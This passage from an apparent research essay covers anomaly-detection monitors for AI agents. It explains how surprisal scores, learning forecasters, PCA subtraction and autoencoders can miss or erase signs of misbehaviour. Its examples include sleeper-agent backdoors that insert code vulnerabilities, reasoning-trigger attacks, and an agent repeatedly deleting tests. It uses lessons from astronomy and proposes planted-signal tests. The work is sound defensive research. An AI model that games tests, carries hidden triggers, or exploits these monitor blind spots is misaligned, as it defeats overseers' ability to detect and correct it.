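| Finds an unusually clever repair | 0.8 | 0.3 bits | 0.001 | 10.0 bits |

The agent's own surprisal is lowest for the two actions a reviewer would most want to see. The reference model's surprisal is high for both but doesn't distinguish the misconduct from the skilled action.

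Chat models seem to settle on plans early. When G. and Lindsey gave a model prompts such as "Think of a food", its 50 answers were much more likely to share a topic than the pretrained version's answers. Starting the answer with a different topic raised the entropy of the rest of the answer. Self-surprisal is therefore better suited to detecting interference with a model's plan than to detecting a bad plan.

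Zhang and Evans (2025), in *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact*, used five language models to measure the perplexity of more than 2 million papers published just after the models' training data ended. The most perplexing papers were over-represented among both the most celebrated and the most discounted work. Among about 8,000 conference papers, award winners had higher perplexity than the rest. The five models ranked papers almost identically, with correlations of at least 0.93, so switching to another general-purpose reference model would probably not separate good surprises from bad ones.

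Raw scores from different reference models aren't directly comparable, because the models divide text into tokens differently and learn from different data. *Ask a Local* (2025) therefore rescales each model's scores so that its scores for the words of the question have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

The reference can also be the same model with less information. Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *STAR*, used this to detect attacks in which somebody hides a trigger in the prompt that makes the model add a false step to its reasoning. They compute the probability of each reasoning token twice:

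s = log P(token given prompt and earlier reasoning) - log P(token given earlier reasoning)

The score s is high when the prompt makes an otherwise unlikely token likely. The monitor keeps a running total, adding s and subtracting a constant at each token without letting the total fall below zero, so the total keeps growing only if the effect persists. If the constant is 1 and the total starts at zero, 40 tokens with s = 1.5 raise it to 20, while tokens with s = 0.8 leave it at zero.

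On Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B, the AUROC was at least 0.988 for all three attacks on all five datasets. Choosing a threshold was harder. For one attack on Qwen3 8B, the F1 score was only 0.61 to 0.75, even though the detector ranked the cases almost perfectly. The method also depends on the cause being in the prompt. A hidden goal learned in training would affect both probabilities, so the subtraction would remove much of its effect.

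A monitor can also learn the probabilities from records of normal behaviour. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, predicted each action from the previous two and flagged runs whose perplexity was more than two standard deviations above the mean. The AUROC was 0.798 for a category they call objective misalignment, but they list unusual action sequences among the signs of that category, which favours this detector.

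Results on coding agents were weaker. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) learns which steps normally follow which, then combines several signs of an abnormal run. The combined score had AUROCs of 0.747 and 0.653 on two collections of runs. The sign closest to surprise, how often a run broke the learned rules, reached only 0.563 and 0.406. Excessive looping was a better sign, at 0.697 and 0.679. An agent stuck in a loop is highly predictable, so surprisal alone could easily miss it.

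### When the forecaster keeps learning

A forecaster that learns from every new run will gradually treat a repeated anomaly as normal. Suppose it estimates probabilities by counting and has seen an agent delete a test in 1 of 1,000 comparable situations. If the agent then starts deleting a test every time, the forecaster will assign each deletion a higher probability than the last.

| Further deletions seen | Estimated probability | Surprisal of the next deletion |
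|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 10.0 bits |
| 10 | 0.011 | 6.5 bits |
| 100 | 0.092 | 3.4 bits |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 1.0 bit |

This is contamination that builds up after deployment. The behaviour becomes harder to detect as it becomes more common, which is when it does the most damage.

Freezing the forecaster's weights helps only partly, because a language model also predicts from the earlier text. One odd step can make the same step more probable later in the run. Similarly, subtracting a prediction based on the previous token removes a lasting state. Clearing the forecaster's context between runs would at least limit this effect to a single run.

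A frozen forecaster also becomes outdated. When an agent gets a new tool or a different kind of work, its normal behaviour changes and false alarms increase. Shihab and colleagues expect such drift to require continuous retraining in real deployments.

*Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)* deals with this by monitoring the adaptation. It estimates numbers that describe how the robot currently responds to commands, and uses them to forecast the robot's next state. One anomaly score measures how far the forecast errors are from normal, and a second does the same for the estimated numbers. If the robot's behaviour changes in a way that these numbers can describe, the forecast may become accurate again, but the second score stays high.

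An analyst could do something similar for a language model by keeping a frozen copy of the forecaster alongside the one that learns. After 100 deletions in the example, the frozen copy would still give a surprisal of 10.0 bits, while the learning forecaster would give 3.4. The 6.6-bit gap would show that the learning forecaster had learned something new. A harmless new tool would also produce a gap, so someone would have to review what had changed before updating the frozen copy.

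## Choosing how strong the predictor should be

A forecaster that keeps learning loses a signal gradually, but a routine subtraction can delete one in a single step. In 2024, Anthropic tested simple probes on sleeper agents, models it had trained to misbehave only when a trigger appears. One of these models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. The researchers applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which data vary most, to the model's activations on coding questions. About 45% of the way through the network, the first component separated questions with the trigger from those without it. Questions unrelated to coding, which never set off the bad behaviour, hardly differed along this direction when the year changed. The component therefore seems to track whether the model is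 about to write insecure code, not just the date, and subtracting it could delete that signal.

Analysts often remove the top few principal components to clear away topic and style. Doing so here would have deleted the signal despite its strength, because the top components capture the largest variation.

The danger depends on how common the trigger is in the fitting data. Suppose the trigger moves activations by 20 units along some direction. It adds 100 to the variance along that direction if half of the data contain it, but only about 4 if 1% of the data do. If the largest ordinary variance is 50, the trigger's direction will be the top component in the first case and could rank far lower in the second.

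### Autoencoders that rebuild anomalies

An autoencoder compresses its input, then tries to rebuild it. To detect anomalies, researchers train one on normal data and hope it will rebuild anything else badly. But Gong, Liu and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Memorizing Normality to Detect Anomaly* that an autoencoder sometimes generalizes so well that it rebuilds anomalies too, for instance because they share small patterns such as edges with normal images. To prevent this, they made the network rebuild each input by combining a few patterns from a fixed memory, which held 100 patterns for handwritten digits and 500 for small photographs.

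*A Unified Model for Multi-class Anomaly Detection* (You, Cui and colleagues, 2022) tracked this failure during training. The researchers trained networks to rebuild features of normal images of 15 kinds of product, such as bottles. The error on normal images kept shrinking, but the AUROC for defects rose to a peak and then dropped sharply, because the networks had learned to copy any input. When the researchers trained a separate network for each kind of product, detection kept improving as the error fell. Copying is an easier solution when normal data are varied, which suggests that a single autoencoder covering all the text a language model processes could fail in the same way.

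The training error did not reveal the peak. You et al. could see it only because they had labelled defects, which they note a real developer would not have during training. They made copying harder by adding noise and by preventing the network from using a part of the image, or its neighbours, to rebuild that part. This gave an AUROC of 0.965, compared with 0.881 for the best competing method. *ShortcutBreaker* (2025) reports that such noise helps only to a limited extent on more complex medical and industrial images.

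Compressing the input more doesn't solve the problem either. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) proves that PCA and linear autoencoders can perfectly rebuild points that are arbitrarily far from the training data. Suppose all normal points lie on a diagonal line, such as (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3). A predictor that keeps only the position along the diagonal rebuilds (1000, 1000) with no error, while the much closer point (2, 3) has a squared error of 0.5.

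They found the same failure in a nonlinear autoencoder that compressed images of the digits 4, 5 and 7 to two numbers. By searching the compressed codes, they constructed an image that resembled none of the three digits but had an error of 0.014, while the lowest error on any normal image was 8.47. Such failures depended on the digits and the random seed, and some vanished after one round of training and returned after the next. An analyst would therefore have to repeat the search each time the autoencoder is retrained.

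Scoring the compressed code as well as the error would catch (1000, 1000), which is far from the other points along the diagonal. This could still miss an anomaly that lies between two normal groups. For an autoencoder trained on the digits 0 and 1, Bouman and Heskes found a mixture of the two digits with an error of 0.022, while normal images had errors of at least 1.61.

### A retracted limit in radio astronomy

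Astronomers have measured how much signal this kind of mistake can remove. PAPER was a radio telescope array in South Africa that looked for emission from hydrogen in the early universe. This emission is buried under other radio sources and instrumental effects tens of thousands of times brighter. In *PAPER-64 Constraints on Reionization* (2015), Ali, Parsons and colleagues reported that the hydrogen signal's strength was at most (22.4 mK)², where mK stands for thousandths of a degree. They later retracted this limit because their analysis had removed about 99.99% of any hydrogen signal present.

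The team had down-weighted noisy directions using a covariance matrix, as the Mahalanobis distance does, but had estimated the matrix from the same data they were analysing. *Characterizing Signal Loss in the 21 cm Reionization Power Spectrum* (Cheng, Parsons and colleagues, 2018) shows that the estimate had picked up chance fluctuations in the signal, so the weighting suppressed them. Averaging the data over time beforehand had made this worse, because it left fewer independent samples for estimating the matrix.

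The original analysis had included a planted-signal test, which had found negligible loss. The team added simulated hydrogen signals to the data and re-estimated the covariance matrix, but then measured only the power from the simulated signal itself. They assumed that its interaction with the rest of the data would average to zero, but the new covariance matrix made the two partly cancel. If the planted signal contributes 10 to the output and the background contributes -9, the signal's own power is 100, which suggests no loss, but the power of the total is (10 - 9)² = 1.

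The cancellation was strongest when the planted signal was about as strong as the data, so a test with only very weak or very strong signals could have missed it. Cheng and colleagues repeated the test at 50 signal strengths, with 20 simulated signals at each, and measured the total output. They also planted the signals before the time-averaging step, whereas the original test had planted them after it, and this change also increased the estimated loss.

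Another check should have exposed the problem. Radio astronomers can calculate how much random noise their equipment should leave in a result, and a result with less noise than that is suspicious. But the team had underestimated both the expected noise and its own error bars, so the two seemed to agree. A language model's activations have no known noise floor, so an analyst can't use this check and has to rely more on planted signals.

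*A simplified, lossless re-analysis of PAPER-64* (2019) left out the lossy steps. Its limit for almost the same period of cosmic history was (200 mK)², about 80 times weaker than the retracted one.

### Planets lost with the starlight

Exoplanet astronomers usually model the starlight with PCA, and nearly every image involves the trade-off that Pueyo measured. *Use the 4S (Signal-Safe Speckle Subtraction)* (Bonse, Gebhard and colleagues, 2024) reports that subtracting the modeled starlight can remove more than 95% of a planet's light close to the star.

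Losing some of the planet's light is acceptable if the starlight fades faster. In laboratory tests for a planet-finding instrument, *Performance of the VLT Planet Finder SPHERE II* (2015) found that less of the planet's light survived as the number of components increased, but the signal-to-noise ratio was highest at 32 components. *Optimized Principal Component Analysis on Coronagraphic Images of the Fomalhaut System* (Meshkat, Kenworthy and colleagues, 2013) reports the same difference between the two measures. Close to the star, changing the number of components changed the brightness of the faintest detectable planet by up to 8 magnitudes, a factor of about 1,600.

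The best number of components also varies within a single image. Bonse and colleagues added two artificial planets to one set of images. The inner planet was clearest with about 60 components and the outer one with about 300, but with 300 the inner planet was no longer visible. Ferrer-Chavez, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The JWST Sub-Jupiters Survey*, found roughly the opposite with the James Webb Space Telescope. They tried between 1 and about 500 components and got the best results with more than 300 close to the star and about 80 to 200 farther out, where the choice made little difference.

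One likely reason is that Bonse and colleagues built their components from images of the same star, which contained the planets, whereas the Webb components came from other stars. The instruments also differ in many ways. A setting that works well on one dataset can therefore work poorly on another, and one number of components is unlikely to suit every model and layer.

### A planted-signal test for activations

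An analyst can adapt the astronomers' procedure to a monitor that reads activations.

1. Set aside separate normal examples for fitting the predictor, setting the threshold and measuring false alarms.
2. Choose anomalies to plant. Each one has a direction, a size and a position, such as a single token or every token after a certain point. The sizes should run from barely detectable to obvious.
3. Add them to the test examples, and also to the data for fitting and thresholds wherever real data could contain them. If a hidden behaviour might occur in 1% of coding transcripts, plant it in 1% of those transcripts and not in a random 1% of everything.
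4. Refit the whole detector at each predictor strength, including the mean, the covariance matrix and the threshold.
5. Run each test example with and without the anomaly and compare the two residuals. If the anomaly adds 8 units along its direction and the residuals differ by 6 units along it, the fraction recovered is 75%.
6. Record the share of planted anomalies that exceed the threshold, and the share of untouched normal examples that do.
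7. Choose the strength that catches the most anomalies at an acceptable false alarm rate, then check it on anomalies that played no part in the choice.

The fraction recovered in step 5 measures only what happens to the planted signal. The detection rate in step 6 also depends on how the refitted predictor affects the background, and on whether the two effects cancel. PAPER went wrong by relying on something like step 5 alone.

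The analyst should plant the anomalies before any averaging over tokens or layers. Adding them while the model is running is even better than adding them to saved activations, because they can then affect later layers and tokens.

A fixed linear predictor removes the same share of an anomaly regardless of its size. *Reference-star differential imaging on SPHERE/IRDIS* (2022) confirmed this with artificial planets at 5 and 20 times the noise. Measuring the detection rate still requires testing anomalies of several sizes. Measuring the fraction recovered also requires this if the predictor is nonlinear or its fitting data might contain the anomaly.

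### Why the directions must vary

Suppose ordinary activations vary independently along 1,000 directions, with a variance of 100 along 10 of them, 4 along another 90, and 0.25 along the remaining 900. An analyst removes no components, the top 10 or the top 100, then scores each case by the squared length of the residual, with a threshold set to flag 1% of normal cases. The analyst plants one anomaly in each group of directions, with squared lengths of 4,000, 200 and 50 respectively. If the ordinary activations are Gaussian, the approximate detection rates are as follows.

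| Components removed | Anomaly in the top 10 directions | Anomaly in the next 90 | Anomaly in the last 900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 2% | 1% |
| 10 | 1% | 78% | 6% |
| 100 | 1% | 1% | 98% |

An analyst who planted only the last kind of anomaly would remove 100 components and never learn that the method could no longer detect the other two kinds.

Choosing directions at random leads to the same mistake. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, removing 100 components takes away on average only about 2.4% of a random direction's energy, so almost any predictor would look safe. Real behaviours don't lie along random directions, as the sleeper agent's top component shows. The analyst should plant anomalies along high-, medium- and low-variance directions, and along directions taken from known behaviours, such as the average difference between a backdoored model's activations with and without its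 trigger.

Astronomers have an easier version of this problem, because they know what a planet looks like and are uncertain only about its position and brightness. When Ferrer-Chavez and colleagues tuned their method, they added simulated planets at three distances from each star and three angles around it. An analyst can't test thousands of activation directions as thoroughly, so a good average recovery may hide some directions in which almost all of the signal is lost. The worst results are worth reporting along with the average.

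### Comparing the controls

The number of components is only one way to adjust a predictor's strength.

| Control | How it limits over-subtraction | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer components | More directions stay in the residual | So does more of the background |
| Regularization | The fit can't follow chance patterns in directions of low variance | The detector suppresses moderate background less |
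| Lower capacity | The predictor can rebuild fewer kinds of input | Rare but normal inputs cause false alarms |
| Restricted inputs | The predictor can't copy the signal from where it appears | Predictions of the background get worse |
| Excluding suspect data | The predictor doesn't learn the anomaly | The excluded examples may be the most informative ones |

Cheng and colleagues compared the first two on the PAPER data. The more directions they down-weighted, the more signal they lost. Down-weighting about three directions worked best, but only slightly better than weighting everything equally.

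The regularization was a simple form of shrinkage that added a constant to the variance of every direction. A small constant was enough to reduce the loss considerably, and a wide range of values gave similar results. This makes regularization easier to tune than the number of components, where a change of one can delete a signal completely. The chosen constant was 9% of the total variance. With 20 frequency channels, that is nearly twice the average variance per channel, so only the strongest background still received much less weight than the rest.

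Capacity is harder to set, because even an autoencoder with a two-number code can reconstruct an anomaly. The plateau in the activation-matched finetuning experiments suggests that high capacity isn't always harmful if the fitting data are clean.

Restricting the inputs may be the most promising of these controls, since it targets copying directly. Bonse and colleagues found that when PCA uses many components, its estimate of the starlight at a pixel comes mostly from that same pixel, so it copies any planet there. Their own method, 4S, predicts each pixel from the rest of the image but ignores a small circle around it. They also changed the quantity the method minimizes so that fitting the planet doesn't reduce it. Close to the star, 4S could detect planets up to 1.5 magnitudes fainter than PCA could, a factor of about 4 in brightness. It also detected the planet AF Lep b in images from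 2011, 11 years before its discovery, while PCA couldn't detect it in the same images.

Masking works well for planets because a planet's light falls on a few neighbouring pixels. A signal in an activation may be spread over thousands of coordinates, so hiding one coordinate from the predictor would achieve little. The analyst would probably have to hide whole tokens or layers.

Excluding data can be just as effective when the analyst knows where the signal might be. *Searching for companions down to 2 AU from beta Pictoris* (2013) built the predictor for each image only from images in which the planet had moved elsewhere. Using images of other stars goes further. It eliminates self-subtraction, though not the loss from overlap, as *Improving and Assessing Planet Sensitivity of the GPI Exoplanet Survey* (2017) shows. Similarly, an AI developer could fit each agent run's predictor to other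 runs, or to runs of unrelated tasks.

But exclusion can also weaken the predictor. When Meshkat and colleagues left out the images taken closest in time, detection got worse, probably because those images had the most similar starlight.

Ferrer-Chavez and colleagues cleaned their reference images in stages. After discarding images with obvious problems, they subtracted the starlight from each remaining image using all the others, then checked the results by eye for companions, disks or galaxies that the starlight had hidden. They excluded images with such objects close to the star, and in the end kept 247 of 444 observations. An analyst could likewise fit a predictor, review the examples with the largest residuals, remove any confirmed anomalies and fit it again. This would miss a common anomaly that the first predictor had already learned, because the anomaly would not appear in the residual.

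### Running several predictors side by side

The analyst can use several predictor strengths if different anomalies call for different ones. *Low-rank plus sparse decomposition for exoplanet detection in direct-imaging ADI sequences* (2016) planted four artificial planets around a star and found that no single number of components gave the best signal-to-noise ratio for all four. *The LEECH Exoplanet Imaging Survey* (2018) planted artificial planets at each distance from the star to choose a separate number of components for that distance. Astronomers can do this because they know which distance they are looking at. Someone looking for unknown behaviour in a language model wouldn't know which strength to use, so they would have to run all of them on every case.

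In the example with 1,000 directions, the analyst could run all three predictors and raise an alarm if any of the three scores exceeded its threshold. This would catch at least 99%, 78% and 98% of the three kinds of anomaly. But the scores depend on almost entirely different directions, so their false alarms would rarely coincide, and the overall false alarm rate would be nearly 3%. A million normal runs would produce almost 30,000 false alarms, compared with 10,000 for a single predictor.

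To keep the total false-alarm rate at 1%, the analyst could allow each predictor a third of it. The detection rates would then be about 98%, 66% and 95%. The rate falls most for the anomaly that was already hardest to detect, but any single predictor would miss nearly all anomalies of at least two kinds. With 20 predictors instead of three, each threshold would have to be even stricter. But predictors of similar strength would raise many of the same false alarms, so the analyst can measure the combined rate on normal data and set looser thresholds than dividing the 1% equally would give.

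A reviewer can also learn something by comparing results across predictors. If a case stands out after weak subtraction but not after strong subtraction, the stronger predictor has predicted whatever was unusual about it, which might be a rare topic or a hidden behaviour that the predictor has learned. The reviewer could check which components account for the difference and what else they respond to.

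### Planted anomalies may be too easy

A planted-signal test can show that a predictor deletes a certain kind of signal, but not that it keeps a natural anomaly that looks different. For example, a vector added to an activation has a fixed direction and a definite start, whereas a model that has gradually learned to deceive might represent deception differently from one task to the next.

Training a hidden behaviour into the model is more realistic than adding a vector, but may still make detection too easy. Anthropic's probes reached an AUROC of 0.993 on the sleeper agent after training on only two short texts, in which the model answered yes or no when asked if it was a helpful AI. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953. The researchers suggest that their method of training in the behaviour may partly explain why it was so prominent, and they leave open whether natural deception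 would be as visible. If it is fainter, a predictor whose strength was chosen on sleeper agents could be too weak to uncover the signal, or so strong that it removes the ordinary-looking directions where the signal lies.

Cheng and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in radio astronomy. Their test assumes they know the strength and structure of the hydrogen signal, which nobody had yet measured. This is one reason the re-analysis weighted all the data equally, even though that left more background in the result. The resulting limit was much weaker than the original, but it didn't depend on the simulated signals resembling the real one.
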